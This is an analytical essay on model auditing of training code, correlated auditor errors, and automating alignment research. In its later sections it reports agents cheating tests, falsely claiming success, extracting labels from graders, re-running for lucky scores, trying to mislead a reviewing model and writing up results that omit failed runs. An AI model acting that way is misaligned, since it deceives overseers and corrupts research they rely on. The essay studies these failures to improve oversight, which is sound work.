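A suitable test could contain 300 pairs of small training programs, with 100 pairs for each kind of error. Half of the errors would be inserted deliberately, and the other half would be mistakes that people or models made while writing a program for a stated aim. Hu and colleagues saw models make such mistakes while writing physics simulations, such as halving a time step that the code had already halved.

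| Kind of error | Examples of faulty code | Correct code that looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Policy loss without its minus sign; KL penalty subtracted from the loss | KL penalty subtracted from the reward |
| Loss | Mean of means with answers of different lengths; padding counted as part of an answer | Mean of means with equal numbers of tokens |
| Estimator | k1 in the loss; k3 in the reward; the unfamiliar estimator above | k3 in both the loss and the reward; a factor that always equals 1 but supplies the gradient |

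Some correct copies would contain code from the last column, so an auditor can't succeed by flagging whatever looks unusual. The testers would also make a harmless edit to both copies of each program, because *Beyond Single Bugs* warns that injected code can show a sudden change of style, which a model might use as a clue.

Every program would come with a statement of its aim, and half the pairs would also come with the formulas. The auditor would report separately whether the code matches any formulas it was given and whether the gradient matches the aim. Its answers could then be scored without settling the dispute over k3 in the loss.

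The testers would establish the right answers by enumerating every case in a small version of each problem. A specialist who had not written the program would also rederive the formula. The testers would then do training runs to measure how much damage each error does.

Each model would review five variants of every program, once by reading only and once with permission to run code. The testers would record what it runs. In an exploratory test by Farrag, a coding agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it ran only its own rewrite of the program it was supposed to check. Before the main test, the testers would use separate practice programs to set each model's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is about 5%.

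For comparison, 20 people who write such training code would each review 30 of the 600 programs, with half an hour for each and never both copies of a pair. They would have the same information and scoring rules as the models. A second group of 20 would do the same, but with a model's reports to consult. The results would show whether the model finds more errors than a specialist, and whether its reports help a specialist find more.

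Showing that a model can work alone would take a much better result. To show with 95% confidence that its recall for one kind of error is above 95%, the model could miss at most one of 100 such errors. Missing two would be too many, because an auditor with 95% recall would have a 12% chance of missing two or fewer.

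## How missed errors accumulate

An error that one check misses can distort the work of people who never see the faulty line. In the best-documented case, two errors made supervised fine-tuning look less effective than it is, and several research groups then reported that their new methods beat it. People both wrote and overlooked the faulty code, so the case is not evidence about how well language models audit.

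### A weak baseline and the papers that inherited it

The new methods mix supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, whereas the standard practice is to do one after the other. Limozin and colleagues traced the weak baselines to the DeepSpeed error described earlier and to a mean of means in OpenRLHF, a training library that uses DeepSpeed. The graphics processor correctly summed the gradients of all the micro-batches, but DeepSpeed copied them to the optimiser in main memory after the first micro-batch and not after later ones.

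Suppose the four micro-batches in an update give gradients of −1, 2, 4 and 3 for one parameter. DeepSpeed divides each by four and should add the results to get 2, so the optimiser should lower the parameter. With the error, the optimiser receives only the first micro-batch's share, −1/4, and raises the parameter instead. Over many updates the direction is still right on average, because any micro-batch can come first. The gradient is also about a quarter of the correct size, but this matters little with Adam, the optimiser in these runs, which divides each step by the gradient's recent size. The main harm is probably that three quarters of the examples in each update have no influence. This makes training much noisier, but the model still improves and its loss still falls.

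To measure the errors' effect, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, three times with each version of the software. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.3 with both errors, 49.1 with only the averaging corrected, 53.4 with only the optimiser corrected and 54.0 with both corrected. It scored 53.8 when trained with separately written software. The averaging error lowered the score by less than a point, about as much as scores varied between identical runs, while the optimiser error lowered it by about five points.

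The new methods ran on software that does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser error lowered only the scores of the standard method, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. With the errors corrected, the standard method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best of the five published methods that Limozin and colleagues examined. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has seen less mathematics in training, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. On questions outside mathematics, the standard method averaged 59.9 with the Qwen model, below the 62.5 reported for one of the new methods. Nobody has tested whether the new methods would improve a correctly fine-tuned model.

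The optimiser error remained in the code for about a year and a half, from September 2024 until 2026. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced it while fixing an earlier bug, in which a counter that tracked the micro-batches started at different values in the first update and in later ones, so the program copied gradients at the wrong moments. A comment on that patch had pointed out the new error before it was corrected, and the note on the eventual correction, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, links to the comment. An auditor that finds such errors is therefore of little use if nobody acts on its reports.

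Later papers inherited the weak baseline in several ways. LUFFY, an early method of this kind, used OpenRLHF for its fine-tuned comparison model. Prefix-RFT copied LUFFY's baseline scores instead of training its own. ReLIFT used LLaMA-Factory, which also relies on DeepSpeed, although ReLIFT's exact settings are not public. HPT says only that it tried to follow previous work closely.

A fifth method, SRFT, had a weak baseline for an unrelated reason. Its developers had fine-tuned with a tenth of the learning rate the others used and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this with correct software, the model scored 48.3, the same score that the faulty software had produced with the usual settings. Anyone who compared the two baselines would have seen them agree and become more confident in a number that was more than five points too low.

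The error also seems to have led to a false belief about Llama-3.1-8B. Several papers reported that it could not follow the full instructions given to the Qwen model, and used simpler ones for it. After correct fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B followed the full instructions without difficulty.

Fixing the library does not correct the papers that relied on it. *MOER* (2026) presents another method that mixes the two kinds of training. It appeared about six months after the correction but still calls LUFFY and ReLIFT the most competitive baselines. Its comparisons with them may be sound, but both had scored well below the corrected standard method.

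### Many components, one auditor

A research project depends on many components that all have to be right, such as the loss, the data filter, the optimiser and the evaluation script. If a share f of the components is faulty, the auditor misses a share m of the faulty ones, and there are n components, then

chance that at least one error survives = 1 − (1 − f × m)ⁿ

Suppose each of 200 components independently has a 2% chance of being faulty, which makes four errors on average. An auditor with a recall of 75% misses one error on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a recall of 95%, that chance is about 18%. Reducing it to 5% would require a recall of 98.7%.

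The formula assumes that errors occur independently in different components and that the auditor catches each one independently. Real errors often come in groups, because developers copy code. If the 200 components were 40 groups of five identical copies, the chance that any error survives at a recall of 75% would fall from 63% to 18%. But each surviving error would be in five places, so the average number of faulty components would not change.

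Shared libraries have the same effect across projects. If ten groups write their own fine-tuning code and each has a 10% chance of a serious error, typically one group will get an odd result and the other nine will contradict it. If they all use one library with the same chance of error, there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong in the same way, with no other group to contradict them.

The model also treats all surviving errors as equally harmful. The small effect of the averaging error suggests that many would have no important effect, so 63% is not the chance that the project's conclusion is wrong.

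### Several auditors

If three auditors each miss 40% of errors independently, all three miss 0.4³ = 6.4%.

Suppose that a quarter of the errors are invisible to every auditor, and that each auditor independently misses 20% of the others. Each still misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of errors overall, so testing any single auditor would give the same result as before. But the errors that all three miss make up 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 25.6% of the total. The table shows the effect on the project with 200 components, 2% of them faulty.

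| Auditors | Errors all of them miss, independent misses | Errors all of them miss, a quarter invisible | Chance that an error survives, independent misses | Chance that an error survives, a quarter invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 47% | 67% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.04% | 63% |

With invisible errors, the second auditor brings most of the benefit and the next eight bring almost none.

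Real errors do not divide so neatly into visible and invisible ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for two models that needs only each model's error rate and the correlation ρ between their errors. If the auditors miss shares m₁ and m₂, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

The correlation between two auditors' misses is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both auditors miss exactly the same errors. In the example with invisible errors, 28% of the errors are missed by both auditors, so the correlation is 0.5.

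The formula also shows when less correlated auditors are a better choice than auditors that miss fewer errors. If two auditors each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 25% of errors get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 22%, while lowering each miss rate to 30% at the original correlation reduces it to 17%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

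Most measurements of correlated errors come from tasks other than auditing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of results from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

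Mistakes in the answer key are another, less worrying explanation for the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and appear to share an error. Better models make fewer real errors, so a larger proportion of their apparent errors comes from the key.

Panels of models that vote on an answer give similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

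k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A panel of such judges can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent judges, however many it includes. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors.

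A panel of auditors catches an error if any member reports it, whereas a panel of judges needs a majority. The more informative result for auditing is therefore that all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Part of the reason is that some questions are hard for everyone, but differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the answer, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. By the same measure of independence, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on these questions, though this comparison somewhat favors people because the answers counted as correct were the majority views of human annotators.

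Using models from different companies seems to help little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

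These studies used questions with a fixed set of answers. An auditor reads a program without being told which lines to check, so it overlooks errors more often than it misjudges a line. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of review on 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. In single reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, the two models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They actually missed 65 of the same errors, a correlation of about 0.3.

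The mixed pair still found more errors than two reviews by Claude, 85 compared with 64. Much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better auditor, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The data are also weak, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Claude wrote the material and planted the errors, an automatic rule decided what counted as finding an error, and the number of errors Claude found in a single review varied from 29 to 56.

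Dong has better evidence on errors that nobody finds. Models from six families read each of the 110 faulty Python functions forty times in total and never flagged 32 of them (29%), close to the invisible quarter in the example. Two AI raters judged that for 25 of the 32, the description did not settle what the function should return. More auditors could not reliably find such errors, but a clearer specification would help. The other seven functions, 6% of the total, are better candidates for a true blind spot. More readings also led to more false alarms. Twenty readings by models from three families found 48% of the faulty functions but flagged 36% of the correct ones.

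Every chip design in Mahmud's test had a specification, and all 12 models failed on only one design, because its specification conflicted with the reference design. The share of errors that every model misses therefore seems to depend heavily on how precisely the code's intended behavior is stated. Training code often has exact formulas, which is encouraging, but their purpose may be stated loosely or not at all.

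Models also miss some kinds of error more often than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on scientific manuscripts with 145 errors. Without special instructions, both missed every case in which the text reversed a trend, which is the closest equivalent in prose to a flipped sign. Pixtral-Large, the better of the two, found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims.

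Two studies of ordinary code review give less support for adding models. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 150 code changes and reports that none found anything in 19 of the changes. It also reports that merging a second model's findings with the best model's lowered recall from 29% to at most 23%. Merging two lists can't remove a correct finding, so that comparison probably contains a scoring error and should carry little weight. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), the combination of reviewers that scored best on practice data only tied with the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5%.

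Developers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. The same method would work for sign errors in training code. A developer could show auditors a policy loss with its minus sign and, separately, without it. If two auditors pass both versions, they have missed the same error. However, the method would not detect a shared error if both auditors accepted the wrong version and rejected the right one, because their answers would be consistent.

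### Training authors to pass the audit

So far we have assumed that the mix of errors the code's author makes does not change. But if the author is a model, its developers may train it on the auditor's verdicts, for example by rewarding code that passes. This training changes which errors the model makes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 components containing 20 errors, 5 of which the auditor cannot detect. The auditor finds 80% of the other 15, or 12 errors, so 8 survive. Training then teaches the model to avoid the errors that lower its reward, which leaves only 3 detectable errors and all 5 undetectable ones. The auditor now finds 2.4 errors on average, and 5.6 survive. The code has improved, but the auditor's recall has halved from 60% to 30% although the auditor hasn't changed. Anyone still using the 60% figure would infer from the 2.4 errors found that only 1.6 survived.

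Training could also make the code worse. If the number of invisible errors rose from 5 to 8, 8.6 errors would survive, compared with 8 before training. The auditor would report fewer problems than before, just as it would if the code had improved.

False alarms could cause missed errors to accumulate. An auditor may object to correct code that looks strange, such as a factor that always equals 1 but supplies the gradient of the KL penalty. It may also approve a loss that uses the k3 estimator of KL divergence, because so many programs contain it. A code author rewarded for passing the audit would then learn to replace the correct factor with k3, even when the goal requires an unbiased gradient, which k3 in the loss does not provide.

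The case for this route rests on argument, like the similar claim by Bowkis and colleagues about human feedback. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an author to pass audits of training code and then counts the errors the auditor misses. Such an experiment would be feasible with small programs whose exact gradients the testers can calculate.

### Verdicts that become training data

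An auditor's verdicts can also affect later models through their training data. Developers already use models to filter training text and to supply rewards, as Gorbett and colleagues note. If developers keep only the programs that an auditor passes, the error rate in the collection from the last example falls from 20 per 1,000 components to 8. But invisible errors now make up 63% of the errors, up from 25%, and the code containing them is labeled correct. A new auditor trained on these labels gets no signal that the code is wrong, and a new author trained on the code may copy the errors.

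The filter also discards correct programs that the auditor wrongly flags. If most of these use unusual but valid mathematics, later models will be trained on fewer examples of it and may wrongly flag it even more often.

Models reproduce errors that were once in public code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye et al., 2025) tested seven models on 546 past bugs from Java projects, giving them the code up to the faulty line and asking them to continue. The models wrote the buggy version about as often as the corrected one. On average, 44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to the historical bug, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. The models may have memorised the faulty lines, or the lines may be mistakes anyone might make at that point. Current agents would probably do better, because these models are old and completed single lines without running any code. However, the corrected versions were also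 public, yet the models still repeated the errors.

Using a model's grades as training rewards can make the mistakes it shares with the author more frequent. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It overrated models from its own company the most.

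Errors accumulate by either route only when the auditor's verdict is the only evidence. If developers also test the programs, a faulty program that the auditor passed can still fail a test, and the failure gives the next auditor an example of what the last one missed. But the tests must come from a source other than the models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which test suites written by language models mirrored those models' error patterns.

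### What removes errors again

Replication with separately written software ended the DeepSpeed case, but somebody has to consider such work worth the effort.

Combining different kinds of checks may work better than combining several models. Dong planted faults such as mixed units, swapped columns and duplicated rows in 140 small samples of scientific data. A conventional program, written from the data's documentation, flagged 92 of them and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both missed 28, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent. In Song's test, by contrast, two models both missed 65 errors, when 54 would be expected if their misses were independent.

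The program and the model were good at different things. Terra flagged none of the duplicated rows, which a program finds easily, but it worked out that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres cannot average 1.6 picometres. The near-independence of their results partly reflects Dong's choice of faults, and another selection might have given more overlap. The equivalent for training code would be to pair a model that reads the code with an exact test of the gradient.

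Deliberately choosing dissimilar candidates can also make a set of models more useful. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites work on writing and repairing code in which this recovered up to 95% of the gain that perfectly independent models would bring. That figure is a best case, and it may not apply to auditing, since finding an error in a program is a different task from writing one.

People also discover errors by using the code. Another error in DeepSpeed left part of the gradient out of an average, and how much it left out depended on the number of processors and micro-batches. According to DeepSpeed, users saw loss curves drift apart between settings that should have been equivalent. Developers have also fixed an error closely related to the one Limozin and colleagues found, in which the optimiser received only the first part of the gradient. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient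 loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a case in which it received only the last part.

Because use removes errors, their number does not grow without limit. If errors arrive at a steady rate, the number present at any time settles at

errors added per year × average years until discovery

Suppose developers introduce nine conspicuous errors into a library each year, which users find after four months on average, and one quiet error, such as a slightly biased gradient, which takes eight years to find. In the long run, the library will contain on average three conspicuous errors and eight quiet ones, so quiet errors make up almost three quarters of the errors present even though they are only a tenth of those introduced. Finding quiet errors twice as fast would leave four fewer errors in the library, compared with one or two fewer for conspicuous errors.

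## What this means for automating alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers change the training objective or data, train a model, and measure whether it lies less often or refuses more harmful requests than a comparison model. An error in either model's training code can reverse the conclusion.

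A faulty objective can make a sound safety method look useless. Suppose researchers test whether a KL penalty stops a model from gaming its reward, but they put k1 in the loss, where its average gradient is zero. The model games the reward at every β they try, while the logged KL divergence is correct. They conclude that the penalty does not work, although in effect they never applied one. An error can also make a weak method look effective, as the DeepSpeed error did by weakening the baseline. Errors that make a method look better than it is probably do more harm, because developers build on methods that seem to work and drop the others.

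### How a safety assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether their successors are safe. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it helps to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

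Automating alignment research becomes a problem when tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about how a model will behave in the world. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how relevant the results are. Agents that learn from people's ratings will repeat the systematic mistakes people make in these judgements.

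These mistakes may be hard to spot in review, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce research faster than people can read it carefully, and their later work may rest on concepts that people cannot understand.

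Even if every paper is sound, papers that share an assumption are hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore show nothing, the chance of scheming is

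0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

A bug in a training library that all ten papers use could have the same effect as a false assumption.

In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. Agents would therefore have to perform well on hard-to-check tasks the first time. Developers could train them on tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues see unsolved problems with both approaches.

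Their argument is mainly about future systems, but they also cite evidence from current ones. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### Is training code a task with clear criteria?

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment.

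A missing minus sign and a mean of means fit this definition. Anyone can compare the program's gradient with an exact one on a small problem, and experts will agree on the result. But such an error can still remain in code for years, as the mean of means did.

k3 in the loss fits the definition less well, because specialists disagree about whether it is an error. An omission may not fit either, if nobody has written down what the complete program should contain. "Writing code for an experiment" therefore covers both a crisp task, which is to implement a given formula, and a fuzzier one, which is to choose a formula and a baseline that really test the hypothesis. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point when they write that tasks which appear crisp "contain many judgement calls about details". They give the example of automated red teaming, where an agent searches for bad behaviour in a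 model and has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

Developers can train auditors to find crisp errors without relying on anyone's opinion. They can insert an error into a small program, calculate the true gradient, and reward the auditor for a correct answer. They have no such answer key for whether a formula serves its aim. Auditors may therefore become very good at finding wrong gradients while remaining mediocre at spotting badly chosen objectives. Auditors in the Redwood benchmark were already far better at locating formal errors than poor design choices.

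The same bug can also be harder to discover in alignment research than elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues note that capabilities research usually has easily measured targets. If a bug lowers a model's mathematics score, somebody may eventually wonder why another team's score is higher, although with DeepSpeed this took about a year and a half. But no score will fall if a bug weakens training against deception only in situations that no benchmark covers.

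### Two studies of automated alignment researchers

Two studies published by Anthropic make a strong case for automating some alignment research. Both use outcome-gradable tasks, meaning tasks whose results people can score with a measurement they trust.

The first is about how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, which resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had a small model label pairs of chat answers by which one people would prefer. A larger model, the student, then learned from these imperfect labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

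PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They chose their own hypotheses, wrote the training code and shared their findings with each other.

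The methods transferred less reliably to other settings. The best one also worked for judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only for mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect their own set-up caused the weak result.

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. In each attempt, an agent described a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

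The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

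In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could not propose new training methods, so it had little chance to introduce a new mathematical error.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that their own setting is safer because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

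### What a trusted score catches and what it misses

A benchmark score protects against many coding errors because it measures the trained model itself. If a flipped sign makes the model more deceptive, its score falls and the agents try something else. If the code doesn't match its description but the model improves anyway, the improvement is still real. Nobody has to audit the training code to show that a particular model does better on a particular benchmark.

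The explanation for the improvement can still be wrong. Suppose an agent credits its success to a KL penalty that has no effect because the k1 estimator is in the loss. A team that reads the description and implements the penalty correctly will train a different model, perhaps a worse one. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues had a model compare each method's code with its description and reject the method if the two differed materially or if the description left out something essential, such as the objective. Even the best system on SciCoQA missed some mismatches of this kind, so some probably get past this check too.

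A low score is similarly ambiguous, because it does not show whether the idea or the code was at fault. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the example of gradients that grow out of control. A search guided only by scores might abandon the approach, while an agent that reads the training logs could fix the settings and try again. But an error such as a biased gradient may not show up in the logs.

Scores also give little information about harm that the benchmarks are too small to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they checked with 200 or 300 questions per test. On the instruction-following test, the model's score fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed because the rule rejected a method only if the 95% intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 questions, the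 interval is about 5.5 points either way for a score of 80% and about 6.4 for a score of 70%, so a fall from 80% to 70% passes. Yet if training had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues say that the rule excludes a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

An error in the scoring is more serious than an error an agent makes in the training code for one of 150 methods. The scoring error affects all 150 results instead of one, and the search then favours whichever methods benefit from it.

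The agents in the first study found several such weaknesses, none of which the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could judge solutions without using the weak model's labels. Shortcuts like this kept working on the harder problems meant to expose methods that did not generalise. The agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

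In the second study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure. The true number of cheating attempts could be higher, since a model was used to detect them. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

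### Write-ups that leave out the failures

Agents' own accounts of their work are a poor substitute for checking it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none.

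Both models wrote as if they had succeeded, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both described their techniques in detail, although the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

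Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. An auditor that only compared the code with the write-up might therefore find nothing wrong. It would need a record of every run, including the ones the agent did not report.

Newer models did better, but they probably had the paper in their training data and still did not fully match its result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on broader tasks, drawn from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

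### Who checks the work

If agents' reports need checking, it matters whether people check better with or without an AI assistant. The largest experiment on this comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

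| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could affect the study's claims, for example by changing one of the main variables. The assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, even though they could have ignored ChatGPT and worked the same way. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. The AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms, so their main weakness was failing to notice errors.

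These results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-led teams had to pass files and error messages to a chatbot by hand, whereas current agents open and run the files themselves.

The result for assisted teams may hold for longer, because it also depends on how people behave when they have help. The evidence that over-reliance on ChatGPT explains it is mixed. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors, although the difference was not statistically significant. Teams with more experience of AI seemed to find errors faster. Time spent on prompts may instead have left less time for reading the code.

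Supporters of automation can fairly reply that human reviewers miss silent errors too. People overlooked the DeepSpeed error for a long time, and in Lee and colleagues' study of student projects, the AI reviewer caught mistakes that several human reviewers had missed. Some projects had data in reverse chronological order, and others assumed 365 trading days a year instead of about 252. One of the experts in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* called the human reviewers very good and wrote that AI exceeded them only in checking the code.

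The reply is a good argument against relying on people to read every line, but a weaker one for letting models approve each other's work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors, but expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot. Human reviewers also often miss errors in code because they never open it, which is simple to fix by having them read it. More reading will not help if the author and the auditor are both models that share a misconception about k3.

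Citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes how the company tracks AI's share of its research. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. It did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks. Claude also did the rating, so the figures are an example of a model assessing a model's work.

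People see very little of this work directly. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks and passes about 50 of them to a person. The system seems designed mainly to catch dangerous actions, so it would probably not detect a loss that averages over the wrong tokens.

Public code shows a similar but less extreme trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose 183%. If reviewers spent the same total time, each line would get about a third as much attention. Human comments per thousand lines did fall. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, and the typical rate for changes with such signs was 8 percentage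 points lower. That gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. In the most automated group, fewer than 30% of changes had a human review.

### Which checks to delegate

Models can take over most of the reading. They are best suited to comparing code with its description, because the description gives them a definite reference and a person can easily dismiss a false report. Song used this kind of check in the study of paired reviewers, correcting mistakes that Claude found by comparing the manuscript with the raw data. But even two models together missed many of the planted errors in that study, so code may still be wrong when an audit finds no errors.

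Signs, averages and estimators need a test that runs the code, such as comparing its gradient with the exact gradient on a small problem. A model can write and run this test for every new objective, but a person should check the test's reference objective or, if there is a formal proof instead, the statement it proves.

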